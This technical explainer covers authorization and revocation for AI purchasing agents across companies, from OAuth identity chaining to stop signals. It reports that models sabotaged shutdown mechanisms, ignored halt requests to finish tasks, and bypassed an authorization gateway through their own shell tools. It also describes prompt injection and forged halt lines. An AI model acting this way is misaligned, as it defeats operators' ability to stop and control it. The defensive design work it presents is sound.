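3. The identity provider checks whether company policy lets this application use this supplier on this manager's behalf. If so, it issues a short-lived grant.
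4. The harness presents the grant to the supplier's authorization server.
5. That server verifies the grant, finds the manager's account, applies the supplier's rules and issues an access token.
6. The harness places the order with the access token.

The grant in step 3 might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "manager-417",
  "aud": "https://auth.supplier.example.com",
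  "client_id": "purchasing-agent",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "jti": "...",
  "iat": 1794409200,
  "exp": 1794409500
}
```

The identity provider controls whether the agent may request access to the supplier's server, and with which scopes. The supplier's server determines what the manager's account with the supplier may do, and can grant less access than the company requested, for instance if the account is overdue.

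The manager sees no consent page, because the company's administrators have set the policy in advance. They can block a supplier for every employee in one place, which is difficult when employees grant access individually. The grant shows that company policy lets the agent create orders for her at this supplier, but not that she wanted 40 monitors. A supplier that needs proof of the quantity must get it elsewhere, such as from an AP2 mandate.

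The OAuth working group adopted the draft in 2025, and in November of that year the Model Context Protocol added the procedure as an optional extension. The extension lets a company's identity provider decide which MCP servers its employees' agents may use. The draft builds on a more general specification, OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains. According to *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026), the IETF's steering group approved that specification in summer 2026, and it is on track to become a Proposed Standard.

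### Companies that share no identity provider

Suppose the second supplier gives each customer a separate username and password instead. Its server could check the signature on the grant, but it would have no reason to trust the signer and no way to match `manager-417` to an account.

Identity chaining doesn't need a shared identity provider. As DeCock explains, the company's own authorization server issues the grant, and the supplier's authorization server exchanges it for an access token. The two companies must still agree beforehand on which keys to trust, which claims to send and who pays if the company's server issues a grant for the wrong person. That effort is reasonable for a supplier the company uses every month, but not for one order from an unfamiliar shop.

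Registration is a smaller obstacle. Before a harness can request a token, the supplier's server has to recognise it as a client. Traditionally, someone registers each agent with each partner and exchanges a secret. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* describes an alternative, Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the harness uses a web address as its client ID and the supplier's server fetches its details and public keys from that address. This is still an Internet-Draft, but MCP's July 2026 revision recommends it where no earlier registration exists. The supplier learns which domain the software belongs to, but not whether the manager may spend the company's money.

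### When another company's agent needs authorization

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies give each other work. Version 1.0.0 appeared in March 2026. The work takes the form of a task with an identifier and a status, and an agent can pause a task to request authorization. For the monitor order, this could happen as follows:

1. The purchasing agent asks the supplier's sales agent for 40 monitors, and the sales agent opens a task.
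2. The supplier requires the buyer's approval for orders above $10,000. The sales agent sets the task's status to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains why in a message.
3. The purchasing agent must now obtain the authorization. If it is working on a task for another agent, it can pause that task in the same way, until the request reaches a person.
4. The manager approves, and the harness passes the resulting credential to the sales agent, preferably outside the A2A messages.
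5. The sales agent checks the credential and resumes the task.

A2A standardizes the pause but not the credential in step 4. According to AGNTCY, the protocol's working draft leaves the credential's scope, format, validity and revocation to the agent's developers, the issuer or an extension. One supplier's approvals might last until the task ends and another's only ten minutes, and both would conform to the protocol. The draft also forbids agents from treating the pause as authorization, or assuming that the credential covers later messages on the same task. If the sales agent adds $380 for freight the next day, it can't assume that Wednesday's approval covers the charge.

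An A2A message also has no field that names the requested operation. The sales agent infers from ordinary text whether the buyer wants a quotation or an order, so a policy engine between the companies has no operation name to check. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions. AGNTCY has an interest in filling this gap because it promotes its own identity service. It acknowledges that the service doesn't yet issue credentials tied to a single task.

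Another proposal, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, gives the supplier more control over what the manager approves. DeCock calls it an early draft. The supplier's system refuses the order and returns a signed description of the operation as a Rich Authorization Request, which the agent must pass on unchanged. An authorization server finds the right approver and issues a token for exactly that operation, and the agent tries again. This prevents the agent from describing an $11,560 order as a routine quotation. However, the server that prepares the approval screen must understand the supplier's fields.

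### Rules that a website publishes for agents

Some suppliers have only a website, which the agent has to operate through a browser. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose that such a site publish its rules in a file called `agent-permissions.json`. The agent finds the file at a fixed path on the site, and an individual page can link to a different one. The first supplier's file might look like this:

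```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
    "author": "First Supplier"
  },
  "resource_rules": [
    {
      "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#quote-request",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "rate_limit": {"max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600}
      }
    },
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#place-order",
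      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {"human_in_the_loop": true}
    }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {
      "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Open a second trade account for the same company."
    }
  ],
  "api": [
    {
      "type": "mcp",
      "endpoint": "https://supplier.example.com/mcp",
      "description": "Quotations and orders"
    }
  ]
}
```

`metadata` and `resource_rules` are mandatory. Each resource rule combines a verb with a CSS selector, the notation web designers use to pick out parts of a page. Here the agent may request up to ten quotations an hour, but needs a person's confirmation before it clicks the order button. `action_guidelines` holds rules that don't correspond to a single button, and `api` points to interfaces that the site's operator prefers agents to use.

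The agent's browser software can check the resource rules before each click, so the model can't override them. The guidelines are plain-language instructions to the model, which may ignore or misread them. A malicious site could also use the guidelines for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted input.

The format for publishing a site's rules for agents leaves out enforcement by design. Small sites couldn't afford the infrastructure, the format is easier to keep stable without enforcement, and methods of blocking bots change faster than rules about acceptable behaviour. A site can add its own enforcement and block only the agents that break its published rules, instead of blocking all agents.

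The supplier therefore depends on software it doesn't control. It receives no proof that anyone confirmed the order, and `human_in_the_loop` doesn't specify whether that person has authority to buy. If a redesign renamed the `#place-order` button, the rule would no longer match anything. Agents may also ignore optional fields they don't recognise, so they might not enforce a new modifier for a maximum order value.

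The evidence on whether agents would follow the file is indirect. Marro and colleagues suspect that many would, and they have built a Python library that reads the file and a tool that generates it. These show that compliance is feasible, but not how common it would be. Their precedent is `robots.txt`, a file introduced in 1994 that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid. Large search engines have consistently obeyed it, while scrapers that collect as much data as possible often don't. Search engines have reason to stay on good terms with the sites they index, but a shopping agent has a similar reason only as long as sites reward compliance with access.

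### Amazon's block on Muse

Marro and colleagues expect online shops to welcome such a file and sites funded by advertising to have less use for it. Amazon is both kinds of site, and it blocked Meta's agent Muse on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Muse launched. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse entirely.

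Amazon's Conditions of Use already had a section on agents. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* quotes its definition of an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone else. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* reproduces the rules as they stood on 11 August. Every request must contain the text `Agent/[agent name]` in its user agent string, the header field in which a browser identifies itself:

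```http
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (...) Agent/Muse
```

Agents must also answer truthfully when asked on a page whether they are human. They may not imitate human typing, solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) or get around a block, and they must stay away if Amazon asks them to. Amazon announced similar requirements for its sellers' agents under a separate agreement.

According to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*, Amazon objected that Meta hadn't notified it, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Muse could also open account pages and order histories when a user asked it to. Amazon told GeekWire that such applications "should operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate."

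Meta had previously said that Muse can't see passwords or payment details, because it uses them from secure storage without reading them. Muse also asks the user to confirm purchases, and a second agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Both companies' accounts can be true, because keeping a password from the model protects it against prompt injection, but Meta's systems still store it and Amazon can't inspect them. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* that Meta can in theory access the data in a user's Muse, but is testing a version that would prevent this.

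A recent court ruling had made it more important to establish who was visiting the store. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, and later obtained a preliminary injunction. A US appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026, finding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under federal and Californian computer-access laws, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), who advise companies on such cases. The Paypers explains that, under the federal law, the court regarded the user, not the AI company, as the party accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's terms, however, treat the agent as a visitor with its own duties. The ruling left open claims based on such terms, and Amazon relied on its terms in its message to Muse users.

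### What `Agent/Muse` can and can't establish

If Muse sent the required text, Amazon could count its visits, apply separate rules to it and find its orders in the logs. Giving a false name would break the terms, which could help Amazon in a contract claim.

But anyone can type `Agent/Muse`, so the text doesn't prove that Meta's software sent the request. It also doesn't identify the customer or show that she wanted the purchase. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine compares the requirement to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door. A missing label also proves little, since neither a person nor a dishonest agent would send one. A Web Bot Auth signature would be much harder to fake, but it wouldn't show the customer's consent either.

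The label also makes an agent easier to block. Amazon's terms don't guarantee access to agents that identify themselves, so an honest agent may be blocked while one that imitates a person may get through. A site that wants truthful labels therefore has to offer agents some benefit for using them.

Better identification alone would probably not settle this dispute. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the two companies were discussing a deal by 25 November, and that the main issues were search results and advertising. Amazon earns $68.6 billion from advertising, and an agent can skip the advertisements. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said outside agents would have to provide a "fair exchange of value". Amazon and Meta declined to comment on the talks. By contrast, Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, confirmed that Muse would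 be able to buy through its platform.

### Thirty-two drafts in six months

A shared standard would spare developers from adapting each agent to every site, but engineers haven't agreed on one. At a meeting of the OAuth working group on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find and evaluate them because there were too many for one person to read. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation alone, and several unrelated proposals used the same abbreviation, AIP.

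The deepest disagreement was over whether to extend or replace OAuth. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, said OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. His alternative, AAuth, had three deployments at the time, with four more on the way. Pieter Kasselman distinguished short-term work on existing OAuth systems from infrastructure changes that could take nearly a decade. Fletcher wanted a richer way to represent delegation than the `sub` and `act` claims, and saw auditing as a gap.

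Extending OAuth is the safer choice for the monitor order, because the company and its suppliers can reuse servers they already run. AAuth's few deployments don't show that two large companies could switch to it at reasonable cost. The group's chair gave priority to documents the group had already adopted, and to new ones that attract discussion and people willing to deploy them. These criteria favour proposals backed by large companies, but they also remove drafts that nobody intends to build.

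NIST's ten tenets describe what a good system should achieve, so two products could follow all ten and still not be able to read each other's tokens. But NIST's concept paper came from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstrations from commercial products. A demonstration with a buyer and a supplier using different vendors' products would test whether the drafts work together, which the IETF can't establish by discussion.

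### A common vocabulary or local translation

Bjorn Hjelm complained at the June meeting that people used different names for the same thing and offered solutions before agreeing on the problem. Kasselman doubted that a terminology project would help much, because people start such projects but never finish or use them. Until a common vocabulary exists, each pair of companies has to translate between their terms.

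Translation takes more work as the number of partners grows. If 20 buyers each deal with the same 30 suppliers, they need 600 translations, one for each pair. With a common vocabulary, each company would translate its own terms once, for a total of 50.

Translation can also widen permissions by accident. Suppose the supplier has no `approver` role and maps the company's to `account_admin`, which can also change delivery addresses. The manager's agent then has a power that the company never gave it. Each translation should therefore keep or narrow the permission, and the supplier should refuse any term that has no listed translation.

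A common vocabulary can hide disagreement. If a standard defined the risk levels `low`, `medium` and `high`, a bank and a furniture shop would still disagree about which payments are `medium`. Companies would do better to share the facts behind the label: the amount, whether anyone can reverse the payment, and whether a person confirmed it on a separate device. The company receiving these facts can then apply its own scale. Amounts, currencies, quantities and times are good candidates for a standard because both sides can check them against the order, while each company can keep its own roles and risk levels.

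The two companies should also break "approved" down into facts, such as who approved what, up to what amount and until when. They could test their translation with a few invented orders, including one where the supplier adds freight charges after approval.

### How much the supplier should learn

Identity chaining tells the supplier who originally authorized the order and what she was allowed to do. That helps to establish responsibility, but it can also reveal her name, her role and the company's budget. DeCock describes a proposal for removing such details at the boundary, the Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile. The company's authorization server reads the full internal token, drops whatever the partner doesn't need and issues a grant with the rest. For the monitor order, the grant could be as short as this:

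```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "aud": "https://auth.supplier.example.com",
  "sub": "p-83d1",
  "exp": 1794409500,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "purchase_order",
    "item": "monitor",
    "quantity": 40,
    "currency": "USD",
    "total": "11560.00"
  }],
  "approval_hash": "..."
}
```

The company uses the pseudonym `p-83d1` for the manager with this supplier only, so suppliers can't track her purchases by comparing records. The supplier sees the total it quoted, but not the $12,000 limit or the names of the other agents.

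If the company denies that anyone approved the order, the supplier can't contact the manager and has to rely on the company's records. The two companies could define their own field, `approval_hash`, to hold a hash of the approval record combined with a random value. The company couldn't later substitute a different record without detection, but it could still refuse to produce the original, so the supplier's contract should state how long the company must keep the record and when it must disclose it.

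This works because the supplier can hold the company responsible without knowing which employee placed the order. A private shopper has no employer to take responsibility for orders placed under a pseudonym. Her agent's provider could do so, but it would then have a record of what she buys at every shop, whereas each shop sees only its own sales. For a small prepaid purchase, the shop may need only the payment and a delivery address, not her identity.

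## Changing or withdrawing permission during a task

Once a freight agent and a supplier hold permissions of their own, the manager can't withdraw every permission in one place. Suppose the purchasing agent ordered the 40 monitors from the first supplier at 10:00 on Wednesday and engaged the freight agent at 10:02. At 10:03 the manager learns that a storeroom holds 40 unused monitors, and she cancels the task. The payment isn't due until 10:20, but the order and the freight arrangements are already under way.

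| Still live at 10:03 | Until when, if nobody acts | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent's access token | 10:05 | The authorization server revokes it, and the purchasing system stops accepting it |
| Its refresh token, which the harness trades for new access tokens | Possibly Friday or later | The authorization server revokes it |
| The freight agent's transaction token | 10:05 | The token service refuses to replace it, and the booking system stops accepting it |
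| The agent's access token at the supplier | The supplier decides | The company notifies the supplier and issues no more grants |
| Stored answers to earlier lookups | Up to 30 seconds | Each service deletes them |
| A lorry booking in the booking system's queue | Until the system processes it | The booking system checks permission again and drops it |
| The payment due at 10:20 | Until the gateway sends it | The decision point refuses it, and the server withdraws any approval request from the manager's phone |
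| The $11,560 reserved in the task register | Until the register releases it | The register keeps it until the supplier confirms the cancellation |
| The order itself, PO-8812 | Until the supplier ships | Somebody cancels it with the supplier |

The company should change the task register first, because the purchasing system queries it before every order. If the booking system and the decision point also query it, marking T-5306 as cancelled blocks the lorry booking and the payment too. The company should revoke the refresh token next, since it could otherwise be used to obtain new access tokens for days.

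Systems need to check permission for a queued action both when it joins the queue and when it runs. The freight agent had permission to request a lorry at 10:02. If the booking system checks permission only then, it will still book the lorry at 10:04, even if the permission has been withdrawn in between.

Revoking every permission at once can also stop agents from undoing what they have already done. If the freight agent has already booked the lorry, it can't cancel the booking without a token. The purchasing agent couldn't cancel its order even with its token, because its permission covers only `create`. The company could issue a new permission that allows only these two cancellations, or have a person make them. Either way, the supplier may charge a fee because it accepted a valid order.

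### Why the freight agent's token survives

Revoking the purchasing agent's token doesn't automatically affect the freight agent's. Jones explains that a Token Exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. A server may pass a revocation on to later tokens, but this isn't a general property of the standard.

Chiradeep (2026) wrote on the mailing list of the IETF's OAuth working group that if a user withdraws consent for one agent, the server can refuse new delegations, but agents further down the chain can use their tokens until those tokens expire. Refresh tokens make this worse because a client doesn't have to present the original user and agent tokens again when it refreshes a token, so an agent could keep renewing a permission that the user has withdrawn. Chiradeep proposed that the server check at each refresh whether all the earlier consents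 still stand.

Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services, a co-author of the AI-Auth draft, replied that OAuth already has ways to check for revocation, such as introspection and status lists, and that servers don't typically issue refresh tokens when exchanging one temporary credential for another. Both points are right, but the checks are optional, and a company that doesn't know about the gap has no reason to turn them on. The argument that a gap exists rests on a reading of the standard rather than on a known attack. Chiradeep had cited one real vulnerability to support the wider concern about delegated tokens, but accepted Lombardo's point that it had a different cause.

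The company can link the tokens itself by including the task identifier in each one. The authorization server can then record which tokens it issued for T-5306 and revoke them together.

The company depends on the supplier's server to enforce the cancellation there. According to the passage Lombardo quoted, the draft behind Cross App Access advises that server not to issue refresh tokens, so when the agent's access token expires, the harness has to present a valid grant again. If the grant has also expired, the harness needs a new one from the company's identity provider, which can refuse after the cancellation.

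### Expiry, revocation and pushed events

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. These credentials expire on their own, so ending permission doesn't depend on a message being delivered. The drawback is having to wait for the credential to expire, which takes two minutes here.

Revocation ends a token early at the server that issued it. RFC 7009, from 2013, defines a request that a client can send to revoke a token. A service that looks up tokens detects the revocation at its next lookup, but one that verifies signatures offline doesn't.

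Pushed events reach those services too. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how one system, the transmitter, sends signed security events to another, the receiver. The receiver sets up a stream and requests the types of event it can act on. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight event types, including a revoked session, a changed token claim and a changed risk level. Both specifications are final, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*.

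For the cancelled order, the authorization server could send the purchasing system this event:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "jti": "e7a1-5306-01",
  "iat": 1794409381,
  "aud": "https://purchasing.example.com",
  "txn": "cancel-T-5306",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "opaque",
    "id": "T-5306"
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
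      "event_timestamp": 1794409380,
      "initiating_entity": "user",
      "reason_admin": {"en": "Manager cancelled the monitor order"}
    }
  }
}
```

The profile has no event for a cancelled task, so the company treats the task as a session and puts the task's identifier in `sub_id`. `event_timestamp` gives the time of the cancellation, one second before the server created the message. The server sends a separate event to each receiver and can use the same `txn` value in all of them. The message has no `exp` or `sub` claim because the framework forbids both, to prevent services from mistaking an event for an access token.

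A session-revoked event applies to every session that matches the description of its subject, and a field left out of that description matches any value. If the server named only `manager-417`, the purchasing system would end all her sessions, including those for unrelated orders. The company could add its own `task` field beside her name, but a receiver that didn't understand the field might ignore it and still end all her sessions. If the transmitter declares the field critical, such a receiver must discard the whole event, and the monitor order continues. Using an identifier for this one task as the subject avoids both problems.

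Before it acts, the purchasing system checks the event's signature, issuer and audience, much as it would a token's. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment treat events as anything from background information to instructions it must enforce, so a supplier could receive the event, store it and still ship the monitors. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is stricter. It requires a service that learns of a revocation to enforce it without undue delay and to stop using cached decisions or tokens that are no longer valid. They suggest responses such as ending sessions, fetching tokens with tighter limits and evaluating the policy again.

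The manager may want to reduce the order instead of cancelling it. If the storeroom had held ten monitors and the agent hadn't ordered yet, the server could send a `token-claims-change` event that identifies the agent's token and gives the claim's new value, with a maximum of 30. The signed token would still contain 40, so the purchasing system would have to remember the lower limit until the token expired. The purchasing system should accept only changes that narrow the permission.

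A `risk-level-change` event reports a level of `LOW`, `MEDIUM` or `HIGH` for a user, device, session or other entity. If the company's monitoring service detected the purchasing agent contacting strange addresses, it could report `HIGH`, and the gateway could hold the agent's payments while somebody investigated.

Some products may not support the less common events. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for products that have to work together, and its use cases cover revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer comply with policy. A company that wants to use events to narrow a token's permissions should test that each receiver supports them.

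### When an event gets lost

The framework offers two ways to deliver events, which Backman, Jones and colleagues define in companion standards. In *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, the transmitter sends each event to the receiver, which replies to report success or failure. In *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, the receiver asks for new events at intervals.

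Neither works if the stream has stopped. A transmitter should store events while a stream is paused, but it may drop some, and it stores none for a disabled stream. It can also pause, disable or delete a stream if the receiver is inactive for a while. When events are pushed, only calls to the stream's management interface count as activity, so a purchasing system that only waits for events could lose its stream. However, the transmitter must announce that it is pausing or disabling the stream.

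Cancellations are rare, so the purchasing system can't reliably tell from silence whether the stream has failed. To check, it can request a verification event and include a random value, which the transmitter must return in a signed event. Suppose it does this every minute. If no verification arrives within 30 seconds of a request, it could stop relying on cached answers and query the task register before each order, as the mixed design already does. A broken stream would then go unnoticed for at most about 90 seconds.

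### Ending permission when the task ends

The manager shouldn't have to cancel a finished task to end its permissions. With Chen and Su's `lifecycle_binding` field, the company's task service notifies the authorization server when a task is completed, failed or cancelled, and the server immediately revokes every token tied to that task. Services that receive such tokens must not rely on the expiry time alone, so they have to check whether the token is still valid or subscribe to revocations.

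The company has to decide what "completed" means. If the task service reports completion once the agent has placed the order, the server revokes the permission to pay for it, and the gateway blocks the payment at 10:20. Each permission should end with its own step: ordering when the supplier accepts the order, freight when the lorry arrives, and payment when the supplier receives the money.

If the completion message gets lost, the permission stays active until it expires, which is why Chen and Su call the expiry time an essential fallback. For the monitor order, the register would limit the damage after a successful purchase, because the agent has already ordered its 40 monitors. A lost cancellation message is worse, because the register releases the $11,560 and the quantity once the supplier confirms that it has cancelled the order. If the register still lists the task as active, the agent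 can buy 40 monitors again. The register should therefore close the task before it releases anything.

The task service can resend its message until the authorization server acknowledges it. The authorization server can also check the task's status every few minutes, in case the task service crashed before sending anything.

With a lease, permission ends unless it is renewed, instead of lasting until it is revoked. The authorization server issues a permission that lasts three minutes, and the task service renews it every minute while the task is running. If the task service crashes or its messages get lost, the permission expires. The drawback is that a network fault can interrupt a legitimate order. That risk is worth accepting for payments but not for a long catalogue search.

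If a delayed "running" message arrives after a "cancelled" one, the server must not reopen the task. An attacker who could send a false "completed" message could stop the company's purchases, so Chen and Su recommend that the task service and the server authenticate each other and sign their messages.

### Asking the agent itself to stop

So far, every message has gone to ordinary software. A resource can also ask the agent to stop, which may be its only option if it can't distinguish the agent from the person whose login it uses. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a standard line of text for this, called the Recuse Signal, and tests whether models obey it. The signal resembles `robots.txt` in that it depends on cooperation. A server might send:

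```text
RECUSE/0.2 halt; reason=change-freeze; id=41c7
```

The signal has four directives:

| Directive | When the agent receives it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | On connecting | Withdraw and report the notice to its operator |
| `throttle` | On connecting | Continue, but slowly |
| `warn` | On connecting | Acknowledge the notice and continue |
| `halt` | During a task | Stop, even if the task is unfinished, and report what it has done |

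Munirathinam built versions for SSH, a protocol for running commands on a remote machine, and for two other systems, but tested models' obedience only over SSH. The agents used an isolated account on a live Ubuntu server, where they could run only approved, read-only commands. In the `deny` trials, the model had one tool for connecting and another for running commands, so it could read the server's banner and withdraw before running any commands.

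| Test | Models | Trials with a signal | Controls without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First `deny` test | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Code | 5 per condition, or 2 for Claude Code | 5 for each OpenAI model |
| `deny`, `throttle` and `warn` | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B | 20 per model and directive | 20 per model |
| `halt` | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 20 in tool output, 20 in the prompt | 20 in total |
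| `halt` across vendors | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 20 per model, in tool output | 10 per model |

### Who withdrew at the door

The `deny` task was to report how much disk space was free. In the larger test, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Together, the four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials (82.5%). Without a signal, the five models completed the task in 98 of 100 trials, so the banner clearly caused the withdrawals.

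The 82.5% rate excludes Llama, which registered the banner in only 3 of its 20 trials and never withdrew. Munirathinam attributes this to garbled output, not defiance. A server owner who can't choose which models connect would still want to count those trials, which lowers the rate to 66% of 100 trials.

The milder directives, `throttle` and `warn`, had almost no effect. No model withdrew when it saw either one, which is correct, but `throttle` didn't reduce the number of commands, and no model mentioned a `warn` to its operator in 100 trials. A supplier that wants fewer requests from the purchasing agent should limit them on its own server.

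In the first, smaller test, Munirathinam also told some agents that the server's owner had authorized the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four of five trials, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time. Claude Code treated the server's notice as more authoritative than a claim in its prompt. That would help against an attacker who invents an authorization, but it would also stop an agent that the server's owner really had authorized.

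### Who stopped halfway

For `halt`, the agent had to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest processes. The signal arrived after the agent's first or second command, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the task.

The agents acknowledged the request to halt in all 20 trials where it came in the prompt, but they typically finished the job before reporting that somebody had asked them to stop. They didn't mention the request in any of the 20 trials where it came in tool output.

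Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the halt appeared in tool output, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini had been the least likely of the four models to obey `deny`, so how well a model obeys `deny` is a poor guide to whether it will obey `halt`.

A model may ignore a halt request in tool output as a side effect of good training. Developers teach models to treat tool output as data rather than instructions, so that a line in a supplier's quotation can't redirect them. A model that obeys any stop request in tool output is also easier for an outsider to stop.

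Munirathinam cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with more than 100,000 trials, in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in one case up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Using a benchmark, Zou and colleagues found that strong models also struggle when users change or withdraw a request partway through a web task.

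### Stopping the harness instead

In the last experiment, a small program in the harness, rather than the model, decided when to stop. It scanned every tool result for the signal and ended the run as soon as it found one. Munirathinam tried this with six models on a simulated task, and the harness stopped all 120 runs. When stopping was left to the models, they stopped in only 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's. Across those 120 runs, the agents took 195 further actions after the signal.

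The result of 120 out of 120 follows from the design, as Munirathinam acknowledges, because the program always ends the run when it finds a certain line. The result shows that the code worked with six models' ways of calling tools, and the 60 control runs without a signal show that ordinary output didn't trigger it. The tests don't show what happens if the agent works outside that harness or if the signal never appears in a tool result.

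The other results also have limits. One person designed, ran and scored the study. The tasks were short and harmless, and an agent that finishes two read-only commands before reporting a halt shows little defiance. An automated rubric did most of the scoring. Munirathinam had to correct it twice, once because it counted the account name `recuse-demo` as an acknowledgement, and checked only a sample of 30 trials by hand in the five-model test. Twenty trials are also too few to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that a model that stopped in all of them would ignore about one halt in six.

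Most of the models are old, too. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest model, Claude Sonnet 5, was tested only in the simulated task, where it stopped on its own in at most 5 of 20 runs. The rates for individual models aren't reliable estimates for their successors. Munirathinam has released the code and logs, so a company can repeat the trials with the models it uses and replace the disk check with a purchase.

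For the monitor order, the authorization server should send the cancellation to both the harness and the services. The harness then refuses further tool calls and can give the model one last turn, without tools, to report what it has done. The company can check that report against the task register before it cancels the lorry.

### Forged stop messages

Anyone who can show the agent text can write `RECUSE/0.2 halt`. A seller not on the approved list could hide the line in a product description to keep the agent from buying elsewhere. The program that stopped 120 out of 120 runs would stop the agent just as reliably here, since it checks for the text but not who wrote it. The control runs tested only harmless output. Munirathinam accepts that a malicious server could send the signal to manipulate an agent, and doesn't present the signal as a security control.

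A false stop usually does less damage than a false permission, but it could still make the agent miss Friday's deadline. If the stop comes after the agent has ordered from the second supplier and before it cancels its order with the first, the company is left with both orders, 80 monitors in total.

Over SSH, how far an agent can trust the message depends on whether it arrives in the banner or in command output. The client checks the server's key before the banner appears, so a client that already knows the right key can tell that the banner comes from that server. The agent can't be sure that text in command output originated with the server, because a command can print a file that somebody else wrote.

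A supplier that wants to stop the purchasing agent could send a signed event to the harness, much like the cancellation event above. The harness would handle it in three steps:

1. It verifies the signature with a public key from an address in its own settings and, as with a signed order, checks that the message is addressed to it, recent and not a repeat.
2. It checks what the sender may stop. The first supplier can end the agent's work on its own site, but not an order with the second supplier. The company's authorization server can end the whole task.
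3. It stops the affected actions, records the message and informs the manager.

The supplier could also put the halt in a header of its ordinary reply and sign the reply. The Recuse specification defines such a header, `X-Recuse`, and the HTTP Message Signatures profile that Kasselman and colleagues describe allows signed responses. The signature has to cover that header and tie the reply to the agent's request. Otherwise, an attacker could attach an old halt to a new reply.

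If the harness finds an unsigned halt in a web page or a quotation, it shouldn't simply obey or ignore the halt. It can hold payments and new orders while it asks the supplier's system, over a separate connection, whether the halt is genuine. If no answer comes, it can refer the matter to the manager.

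## Placing the checks and testing that they hold

A signed cancellation stops the monitor order only if some component checks for it before the money moves, so the company must decide where to put each check. Version 03 of the draft by Jiang and colleagues compares three options: checking only at the final endpoint (the service that carries out the action), checking only at the origin or at each system along the way, and doing both. The table applies these options to three of the draft's threats. A "directive" is a concrete instruction that software derives from the user's request.

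| Threat to the monitor order | Endpoint only | Origin or each hop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed origin: another program on the manager's computer orders in her name | Missed, because the endpoint can't establish which program started the order | Her computer can catch it, but later systems have no proof that it checked | Her computer signs what it established, and the endpoint verifies the statement |
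| Altered directive: an agent on the route changes 40 monitors to 60 | Caught only if the original limits arrive intact | Honest systems may catch it, but the dishonest agent won't report itself | The endpoint compares the order with the limits signed at the start |
| Side route: the payment skips the company's gateway | Caught if the payment service itself checks | Missed, because the payment never reaches the gateway | Caught if the payment service itself checks |

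Checking at every hop also requires every system along the way to receive the manager's limits and interpret them. Jiang and colleagues therefore give each system a different duty. A proxy that only forwards the order verifies the signature. An agent that rewrites the task compares its version with the original limits and may only narrow them. The endpoint must compare the final action with those limits, so it needs to receive them or look them up.

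The combined placement takes the most work, but it is the only one that covers all three threats. It is worth the effort for a payment, though not for a catalogue search.

### Why the endpoint checks again

Agents have also bypassed checks in experiments. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested an authorization gateway with two agent programs that still had their own shell, file and web tools. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

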